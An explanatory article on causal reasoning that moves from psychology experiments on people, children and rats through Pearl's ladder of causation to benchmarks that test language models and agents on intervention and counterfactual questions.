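People's diagnoses were about right, but their predictions were too low because they treated the cause in the question as the only one. For example, a householder who ignored rain in the rainy season would put the probability of a wet pavement at 0.9 when the sprinkler is on, but the correct figure is 0.954.

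Fernbach, Darlow and Steven Sloman found the same neglect among professionals in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (2010). They asked 265 mental health practitioners about a patient with depression and lethargy. One group rated how likely depression was, given the lethargy, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their mean rating rose from 5.9 to 6.7 when the question ruled out every other cause of lethargy, as it should. The other group rated how likely lethargy was, given the depression. Ruling out other causes should have lowered this rating, but the mean barely moved, from 6.9 to 6.8. Some practitioners may have thought the question was only about lethargy due to depression, which the researchers considered unlikely but could not exclude.

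Neglecting other causes makes predictions too low, so it doesn't easily explain why people favoured the inference from mother to daughter. Fernbach and colleagues reply that the eye-colour result rests on a single question. The question about heights gave a similar result, but it was about confidence, and people can be confident in a prediction that is too low. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a review by Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), still counts the greater confidence in prediction as a systematic error. They suggest that people may think of the father's eye colour only when reasoning back to the mother. A father can also prevent his daughter from having blue eyes, so ignoring him may make the prediction too high, which could explain the result.

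Causal knowledge can also improve diagnosis. In a standard puzzle about breast cancer screening, people often overlook how rare the disease is and overestimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has it. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people make this mistake less often when the puzzle gives a cause for the false positives, such as benign cysts.

### Explaining away too little

In a 1995 experiment, Michael Morris and Richard Larrick gave people an essay supporting Fidel Castro. There was an even chance that the author had chosen which side to argue; otherwise, it had been assigned at random. When people learned that the side had been assigned, they became much less sure that the author favoured Castro, because the assignment explained away the essay's support for him.

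Most later experiments have found that people adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Rottman and Hastie concluded this in a 2014 review, as did Ambuehl and colleagues in 2026. In the human data that *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) uses for comparison, people rated one cause only about 0.1 less probable when the other was present than when it was absent, a smaller difference than most language models show. Haste does not seem to cause these errors, since time pressure has little effect on them. In some studies, people do better when they learn the probabilities by watching cases rather than reading a description.

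People may explain away weakly because they don't accept the experimenter's model. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which fifty people reasoned about an invented disease carried by three kinds of mosquito. If the bites reinforce each other instead of contributing independently, a confirmed bite from one kind should explain away the others less. Cruz and colleagues suggest that some people assume such reinforcement, and that others ignore changes too small to seem important. Participants also had trouble combining conflicting evidence when one piece was negative, as when a bite suggests the disease but the absence of a rash suggests that the patient is healthy.

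People also make the related error of seeing a connection that the graph rules out. In the pavement example, someone making this error would treat a running sprinkler as evidence against rain even when they know the season. In 2014, Bob Rehder found this error with chains and common causes. When he fixed the middle variable of a chain, people still judged the last variable more likely if the first was present.

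Some of these judgements may be reasonable if people have a richer model in mind than the experimenters' graph. If jogging were the only common cause of fitness and weight loss, then among people who jog equally often, knowing someone's fitness would not help predict their weight loss. But some joggers also cycle, which affects both. Park and Sloman tested this explanation in 2013. When a cause produced two effects by the same mechanism, learning that one effect was absent lowered people's estimate of the other from 75.8 to 66.5. When the mechanisms differed, the estimate fell only from 75.1 to 72.0. People apparently inferred that the shared mechanism, which was missing from the graph, had failed.

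*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* describes a different explanation, in which people imagine a few possible states of the system, starting with one where everything is present or everything is absent. If they stop too soon, these starting points make the variables seem more closely related than they are. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no generally accepted explanation for all the findings.

### Seeing a value and setting it

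Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested whether people can predict the results of an action after only watching. In their first experiment, people learned about four substances in animals' blood. P raised the levels of H and X, and X raised the level of S. These effects always occurred, and P was high in half the animals.

Anyone who sees that H is high can infer that P is high, and therefore that S is too. If someone injects H instead, its level is not evidence about P, and S is high with probability 0.5. In a second version, H affects S through a chain of causes, so S is always high when H is, whether someone observes the high level of H or produces it. This version served as a control, because a person who distrusted all interventions would get it wrong.

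Across four experiments, people gave different answers for observed and manipulated values, and their answers reflected the direction of the arrows and the strength of the effects. They had never seen an intervention on the system, so they could not have copied the answers from experience, but the instructions had described the causal graph to them. In the pavement example, they were like a householder who has a diary and a graph and correctly predicts what will happen when she turns the sprinkler on.

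In a 2005 experiment by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado, participants read that A usually causes B, that B usually causes C, and that both A and C had happened. They were rightly more likely to say that A would still have happened if someone had prevented B than if they had merely observed that B had not happened.

People also apply the distinction between observation and intervention to choices. In a 2009 experiment by York Hagmayer and Sloman, an action either caused another variable or was caused by it. When participants learned only that someone had performed the action, they judged the variable equally likely in both cases. When the person had chosen the action deliberately or been forced into it, they judged the variable more likely if the action caused it than if it caused the action. Most people in this experiment therefore reasoned about choices as causal decision theory recommends.

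Children learn to reason about causes early. Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed preschoolers a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called "blickets", are on it. When two blocks had set off the machine together and one then set it off alone, children became less inclined to call the other a blicket, which is a simple case of explaining away. When the researchers let children act, the children chose causes rather than events that merely accompanied the effect.

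The primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call imagined an ape that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It might learn to expect fruit when the branch moves, yet never think of shaking the branch itself. Similarly, two-year-olds who have learned that one event predicts another often don't try to produce the first to get the second, whereas children of nearly four do. Two-year-olds do much better if they have seen a person act. In an experiment described by Waismeyer and colleagues (2015), 24-month-olds watched an adult do the same thing to two objects, only one of which produced an effect. The children chose the effective object and, before the effect happened, looked towards where it would appear.

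### Rats that make their own tones

Pearl and Mackenzie place most animals on the first rung. Their example is an owl that learns where a rat is likely to run next without knowing why. They say a few species show signs of the second rung, such as animals that use tools they designed for a purpose, rather than tools they found by accident or copied.

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues challenged this view in *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006). They trained rats with a light that was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by sugar water. If the rats thought the light caused both, a tone would suggest to them that the light had come on and sugar was coming. The experimenters then put a lever in each cage. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone. Each of these rats had a partner that heard the same tones at the same times, but whose own lever presses had no effect on them. A rat that understood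 its own role should expect less sugar after a tone it had made itself, just as someone who rings their own doorbell doesn't expect a visitor.

The rats behaved as predicted. They put their noses into the feeder less often during tones they had produced than during tones they had only heard. The difference was not significant for a noise that had been paired directly with sugar. *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* shows that the experiment was small. It began with 32 rats, but the analysis used 23 because the experimenters excluded five that had poked too seldom in training and lost data from four others.

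A second experiment, with 40 rats, compared this training with a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the sugar. After chain training, a rat that produces the tone should still expect sugar. But during the tone, rats that had produced it poked less after both kinds of training. The predicted difference between the two kinds appeared only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended.

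Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, offered a simpler explanation. A rat that has just pressed a lever is still busy with it and has less time to visit the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, because rats that produced the noise still visited the feeder often, and rats that produced the tone pressed the lever about as much as their partners. Dwyer and colleagues repeated both experiments, recorded lever pressing during the tones, and found that rats visited the feeder less where they pressed the lever more.

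Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, then tested the causal explanation in three further experiments:

- Rats visited the feeder less after pressing an unfamiliar lever, whether they had learned a common cause or a chain. Only rats with common-cause training should have done so.
- After training in which the lever was a possible cause of the sound, pressing it no longer made any difference. A known cause should have explained the sound away.
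- After common-cause training, rats visited the feeder *more* when the sound followed a cue that had previously predicted it. They should have visited it less.

A later replication, *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018), fit neither side's explanation well. It continuously recorded the movements of 20 rats. The rats again visited the feeder less during tones they had made. But they had visited it unusually often in the ten seconds before pressing the lever, and during the tone they spent at least as much time as their partners at the far end of the cage. If the lever were keeping them from the feeder, it should also have kept them from the far end. Their extra visits beforehand and continued interest in the lever would be hard to explain if they expected less food.

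Bowers and Timberlake suggest that hungry rats search for food in a sequence, first nosing around places where food has appeared and then grabbing or biting small objects as if they were prey. A rat that presses the lever has reached the second stage, so its visits to the feeder have just passed their peak. Rats whose lever presses produced no tone showed the same rise and fall in visits. This is strong evidence that the sequence doesn't depend on reasoning about the tone, although each group had only ten rats.

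Even the original interpretation would not clearly put rats on the second rung. During the test, a rat could learn that pressing the lever also causes the tone. The press would then explain the tone, making it weaker evidence of the light, and this inference takes only first-rung reasoning. Bowers and Timberlake make a similar point in another paper from 2018, that the 2006 experiment treated a lever press like any other cause. The rats could also see that the light was off. If they had learned that the light caused both the tone and the sugar, they should not have expected sugar even when they heard the tone without pressing the lever.

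Rats can use what they have observed to guide what they do. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, Polack, McConnell and Miller let rats press a lever that produced a harmless sound, and later paired the sound with something unpleasant. The rats then avoided producing the sound, unless it had stopped predicting the unpleasant event or the event had become less unpleasant. Polack and colleagues argue that associations could support this kind of causal reasoning. However, it would mislead a rat if the sound and the unpleasant event merely had a common cause. The experiments therefore show that rats can choose actions for their expected results, but they don't show that rats distinguish causes from correlations.

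### Judging what would have happened

Maudlin's lamp illustrates that people who can predict the results of actions can answer simple counterfactual questions without abduction. To test whether people also use abduction, researchers need cases where what actually happened changes the answer.

Tobias Gerstenberg, a psychologist at Stanford University, showed people video clips of billiard balls. Ball A hit ball B, which could then roll through a gate, and a block in front of the gate sometimes moved during the clip. Before the clip played, some people judged whether B would go through the gate if A were not there. Others watched the clip and then judged whether B *would have* gone through if A had not been there. The groups' judgements differed because the second group had seen what the block did and kept its movement when they imagined the clip without A.

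Gerstenberg also asked people whether A had *caused* B to go through the gate. Their answers closely matched the counterfactual judgements but not the hypothetical ones. Adults therefore seem to use abduction when they judge what caused a particular event, as Pearl's account of attribution requires.

It is less clear when children begin to do this. Paul Harris and colleagues told three- and four-year-olds about a girl who walked across a clean floor in muddy shoes. Most children could say that the floor would be clean if she had taken her shoes off. But a child can reach this answer from the general rule that clean feet don't dirty floors, without considering what else happened that day.

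Eva Rafetseder, Josef Perner and colleagues told children a story in which two characters walked across a floor in dirty shoes. If just one of them had taken their shoes off, the floor would still have been dirty, but many children said it would have been clean. The researchers concluded that some children do not fully master counterfactual reasoning before the age of 12. Angela Nyhout and Patricia Ganea used a box that lit up when certain blocks were on it. With two such blocks on the box, four- and five-year-olds could usually say that the light would still have come on without one of them. In both tasks either cause is enough on its own, as when rain and a sprinkler each wet the pavement, so the difference in age must come from something else, such as how much of the story a child has to remember.

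### Whether the abilities develop in order

Pearl and Mackenzie connect the third rung with a rapid change in human abilities over roughly the last 50,000 years. They draw on the historian Yuval Harari's idea that people began to cooperate in large groups once they could imagine things that don't exist. They add that imagination made planning possible, so mammoth hunters could compare the likely results of taking eight people or nine. Pearl admits that he cannot prove this history. His proof that the rungs require different information doesn't determine the order in which a species or a child acquires the abilities.

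Adults do not seem to master association before they learn to reason about causes. In the burglar alarm question, they got an association wrong because they were thinking about what alarms do. Waldmann and Hagmayer's participants, by contrast, predicted the results of interventions they had never seen. People probably use the same causal model to answer questions about association and intervention, and sometimes draw the wrong answer from it.

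Children provide better evidence that the three abilities appear in order. Two-year-olds can predict events that they don't try to produce, and children answer simple counterfactuals before they reliably answer those that require abduction. However, the gap between predicting and acting shrinks when toddlers see someone act, and the gap between the two kinds of counterfactual depends heavily on the task. Simple counterfactuals also come early, as we would expect from Maudlin's argument. The evidence therefore supports the claim that children start using abduction in counterfactual reasoning late more than it supports the claim that the three abilities appear one after another. A direct test would be to ask the same children questions from all three rungs about one machine, with equal demands on memory.

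## How machine learning systems fare on the ladder

The miniature Turing test in Pearl's Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference*, covers all three rungs by asking a machine questions of the forms "what is?", "what if?" and "why?". The last column of the table gives the figures from the numerical sprinkler model.

| Question | Answer Pearl expects | Sprinkler model |
|---|---|---|
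| The season is dry and the pavement is slippery. Did it rain? | Probably not. It is more likely that the sprinkler was on. | Rain 0.130, sprinkler 0.976 |
| What if you see that the sprinkler is off? | Then it is more likely that it rained. | Rain 1 |
| If we turn the sprinkler on, will rain be less likely? | No, but the pavement will get wet. | Rain unchanged |
| The sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet. Would it be wet if the sprinkler were off? | No, because the season is probably dry. | Wet 0.153 |

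The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could pass a test of this kind without understanding anything, by looking up each answer in a rule book. Pearl replied that the rule book for a simple story would need a billion entries. A machine without room for them must exploit the structure of the domain, and Pearl thinks that is what understanding means. His reply assumes that the questions are new to the machine. These four questions are now in print, so a machine could answer them with a very short rule book.

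In 2018 Pearl argued that the learning systems of the time could not get past the first rung of the ladder. They worked almost entirely by fitting parameters to data, and he wrote that none of them could predict the result of an intervention it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes. Some researchers objected that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, does more than fit a curve because it also tries to avoid fitting the data too closely. Pearl answered that a system that optimises any property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays on the first rung.

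### From the theorem to machines

The hierarchy theorem supports part of this argument, since a neural network that has only past observations of the pavement has no basis for predicting what will happen when someone switches the sprinkler on.

Pearl's conclusion about machines also requires that the system's data consist only of passive observations and that nobody has supplied causal assumptions, either in the system's design or in the question. The theorem concerns what data can establish, so it doesn't rule out a lucky guess or limit calculation. For example, a system given the arrows and tables for the pavement has enough information to calculate that switching the sprinkler on wets the pavement with probability 0.9315.

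### Learning from actions and from text

Some systems, such as reinforcement learning programs, try actions and receive rewards instead of only observing. A program that sets the sprinkler at random each morning is running a randomised experiment, so its records contain second-rung data. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with his co-author Mackenzie (2023), Pearl accepts this but puts reinforcement learning only at "level one and three-fourths". He says that a chess program can learn which of two moves wins more often, but cannot infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or about the combined effect of two actions.

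A program that keeps a separate tally for each action cannot predict the result of an action it has not tried. A program with a neural network can, and chess programs constantly evaluate new positions, but such predictions may be wrong. For example, trials of a sprinkler alone and of a tarpaulin alone do not show what happens with both, unless the program has some basis for assuming that a tarpaulin keeps off water from any source.

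Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text, much of which reports experiments or states causal claims. The sentence "Turning on a sprinkler doesn't bring rain" states a second-rung fact about sprinklers, even to a model that has only observed the sentence. The model only observes sentences, but their writers had often acted on the world or reasoned about it.

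This changed Pearl's mind. In January 2023, he still answered no in *Causal Inference (CI)* (Pearl, 2023) when asked whether data-fitting methods could ever acquire causal reasoning. By September he was telling Mackenzie that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". The theorem had not changed, but Pearl's conclusion about machines also relied on a premise that was false of language models.

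Pearl tried ChatGPT on his firing squad example. After several prompts, it correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if the first rifleman had not shot, because the second rifleman would have shot him. Pearl still thought the program had no causal model, and he expected it to need prompting from scratch on a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculation. Zečević and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that language models are "causal parrots" that repeat causal claims people have written but do not reason causally themselves.

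Pearl acknowledges that people can also learn a lot about causes from books, although he thinks they add this knowledge to a causal model they are born with. Learning about causes from text is therefore not in itself a flaw in a machine learning system. The more serious objection is that the system can only repeat what it learned. Researchers can test this with causal systems that nobody has written about, where it should fail if the objection is right.

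### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The pavement shows how the proof works. Each morning an agent chooses boots or shoes before seeing the pavement. Boots are right if it is wet and shoes if it is dry, and both mistakes cost the same, so the agent should choose boots when the probability of a wet pavement is above 0.5. Now somebody tells the agent that the sprinkler will be switched off with probability p, and that otherwise the pavement will be hosed until it is wet. The probability of a wet pavement is then:

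p × 0.315 + (1 − p)

This equals 0.5 when p is 0.730. An agent that always chooses well will change from boots to shoes at that value, so an observer who finds the value can calculate that P(wet|do(sprinkler off)) is 0.315. An agent that confused switching the sprinkler off with seeing it off would use 0.458 instead, and would not change to shoes until p reached 0.923. For p between 0.730 and 0.923, it would wrongly choose boots.

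Richens and Everitt use switching points of this kind to recover every arrow and probability among the variables that affect the outcome. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack some weak arrows. When this shortfall is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

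The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well under every change that sets or transforms a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such changes.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. If boots were always best, the agent's choices would reveal nothing.
- The decision must not affect the outcome through the environment. Choosing footwear meets this condition, but operating the sprinkler doesn't. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions of the second kind.

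Even then, the theorem has exceptions of measure zero. It is compatible with the hierarchy theorem because an agent whose training does not determine the causal model cannot be robust in the required sense. It therefore doesn't establish that any existing system has a causal model. Having "learned a causal model" here means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as one. That model covers only the second rung, so two agents could make identical decisions about footwear under every such change and still disagree about whether the sprinkler made the pavement wet on a particular day.

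Richens and Everitt also discuss more direct evidence from a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board states outside the training data.

### Recall, calculation and discovery

A machine can reach a correct answer about the pavement by recalling it from a text such as Pearl's lecture, or by calculating it from a graph and probabilities given in the question. In other cases, it may first have to discover the graph from data or experiments.

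Pearl's four questions no longer show whether a machine is recalling the answers or calculating them, but a small change to the story would. Suppose the owner reverses his usual habits and runs the sprinkler on 10% of days in the dry season and 80% in the rainy season. Seeing the sprinkler on now raises the probability of rain from 0.35 to 0.544, while switching it on still leaves that probability at 0.35. If the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet, the counterfactual probability that the pavement would have been wet with the sprinkler off also changes, from 0.153 to 0.516. A machine that repeated Pearl's answer, that the pavement would be dry because the season is probably dry, would be wrong about the season and give the less likely outcome.

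Researchers build their tests on the same principle. Some tests replace familiar variables with invented words, so that facts about the world don't help. Others also use invented mechanisms, so that no familiar example has the same structure.

### Calculating from a stated graph

The best-known test of all three rungs is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Its program chooses a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten types of question, then turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 94.7% of them correctly when it could reason before answering. Two models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scored 55.5% and 71.0%. Guessing would give about 50%.

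GPT-5.5 did just as well on Jin and colleagues' original questions with invented words (94.1%) and with causal links that contradict common sense (95.2%), so recalling facts about the world can't explain its score. Clarke and colleagues suggest that newer models may instead have learned patterns that the program that generates the questions leaves in every set, since CLadder's questions have been online since 2023 and the models have probably trained on them.

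To show that such patterns exist, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features such as the question's length, whether it contained certain phrases, and a few of the probabilities. It scored 87% overall.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining away | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| Average effect of an action | 96.8% | 99.6% |
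| Effect of an action on those who received it | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Counterfactual in a deterministic model | 48.6% | 94.0% |

A system can answer many of the questions about average effects by simply comparing the first two probabilities in the story. For the pavement, comparing 0.914 with 0.458 leads to the correct conclusion that switching the sprinkler on makes a wet pavement more likely, although both figures are associations. This shortcut would fail for the hypothetical drug that looks beneficial in the records but is harmful on average. A test with more cases like the drug would show whether a system uses the graph.

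Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a correct calculation requires. Removing the graph and the story's background lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With some or all of the probabilities missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Irrelevant details could greatly affect accuracy. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working".

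A high score on CLadder is therefore weak evidence of causal calculation. Clarke and colleagues go further and conclude that shortcuts most likely explain the high scores, but the table gives reason to doubt this. On deterministic counterfactuals, GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% while the random forest did no better than chance, so any shortcut GPT-5.5 used there must be subtler than the ones the researchers gave the random forest.

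Clarke and colleagues also rely on a second benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about events with invented names. When they asked for one-word answers, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with reasoning, whereas their random forest scored 79.1%. The questions and the prompt probably explain this result more than the model's ability does. Chen and colleagues got 75.8% from the much older GPT-4o by leading it through a series of causal steps, and nearly 90% from several models with a procedure based on abduction, action and prediction. In a typical question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, and the model must decide whether Y would occur without X. The answer depends on whether Y has other causes, but the question doesn't include that information. Several older models gave the same answer to every question of a given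 type, which also produces a score of exactly 50%.

### Explaining away without numbers

CLadder's questions about explaining away include the probabilities. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder left them out, as psychologists often do, and gave the same 11 tasks to more than 20 models and 48 students. Each task concerned two independent causes of one effect. Without probabilities, the tasks have no single correct answer, but the pattern of answers shows how a person or model reasons.

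Most models explained away more strongly than the students. They also treated the causes as unrelated when the effect was unknown, which the students often failed to do. The researchers then replaced the variables' names with random ten-character strings and, in some versions, added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, gave nearly the same answers in every version. Many other models were less consistent, but reasoning step by step usually helped. Models had improved quickly. In an earlier comparison, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3 explained away at least partially, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not.

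The students' weak explaining away may have been reasonable, because the instructions didn't say whether to consider unlisted causes. The students allowed for such causes, which weakens explaining away, whereas the models mostly assumed that the two stated causes were the only ones. On a wet day in the rainy season, the probability of rain is 0.38 higher with the sprinkler off than with it on. If unlisted sources wetted the pavement half the time, the difference would be only 0.13, close to the students' average of about 0.1. The students' belief that one cause makes the other more likely is harder to defend, because the instructions said the causes were independent.

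### Testing abduction separately

Many questions that sound counterfactual do not require abduction. *METER* (2026) asks models to reverse a past event in a passage and infer what would have happened. If the passage gives every relevant fact, a model can change one and reason forwards, as it would for an intervention. The model needs abduction only when a relevant fact is hidden and the actual outcome provides evidence about it.

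*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) gives models complete structural equations, written as code, with hidden background variables and up to ten observed ones. The mechanisms are invented and the variables have meaningless four-letter names. GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% on a mixture of intervention and counterfactual questions, and 60.9% on a separate set with medical terms.

An answer counts only if every variable in it is correct, so a model that got each of ten variables right 92% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 43% of the time. We can tell from the scores that GPT-5.5 makes mistakes in long causal calculations, but not whether abduction is the step that goes wrong. Training on similar systems raised a small model's score on the meaningless variables from 14.7% to 39.2%, and also raised its score on the medical ones from 18.3% to 31.1%.

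Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, designed a test that isolates abduction. One of their programs takes an input x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8:

- If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program returned −6 when x was 10. What would it have returned if x had been 20? The result −6 implies that r was 4, so the answer is 24. In the matching intervention question, the model is told that r is 4 and must find the result when x is 20. The two questions differ only in the abduction step, so any difference in scores must come from that step. For strong models of 2025, including o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, accuracy was 25% to 40% lower on the counterfactual version. Those models are now well out of date, but the same design would work equally well for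 current ones.

Vashishtha and colleagues also compared two ways of improving small models. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model helped with programs of the same kind but not with new kinds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also improved performance on new kinds of programs and on arithmetic word problems. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) divides the task differently, testing whether models can identify the relevant variables and the one that changes before they infer the outcome.

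### Discovering the graph

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that CLadder supplies the graph and the numbers, so it tests only whether a model can carry out a calculation. The hierarchy theorem matters more when a system has to find the graph itself. Benchmarks for finding the graph are newer and usually test agents, which are models that can take a series of actions.

*CausalGame* (2026) puts agents in games with traps such as selection bias and Simpson's paradox. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4. In a version where the environment shifts, these two and four other models all scored between 31 and 34. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent without an adequate causal model should have trouble in that version, although a low score could have other causes.

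GPT-5.5's results no longer show how well the best systems perform. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests causal reasoning in agents that analyse data, GPT-6 came first in one ranking and fourth in another, while GPT-5.5 came eleventh in both. *ACED-Bench* (2026) examines how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

A version of the pavement example could test causal discovery on every rung. The agent would receive a switch for the sprinkler and a long diary with meaningless variable names. The diary fits three causal graphs, in one of which the sprinkler causes the season. A competent agent would notice this and use the switch to test whether the sprinkler affects the season. It could then predict the sprinkler's effect on the pavement. If asked how likely it is that the sprinkler was responsible for a wet pavement, the agent should give a range, or state the assumption that justifies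 a single number.
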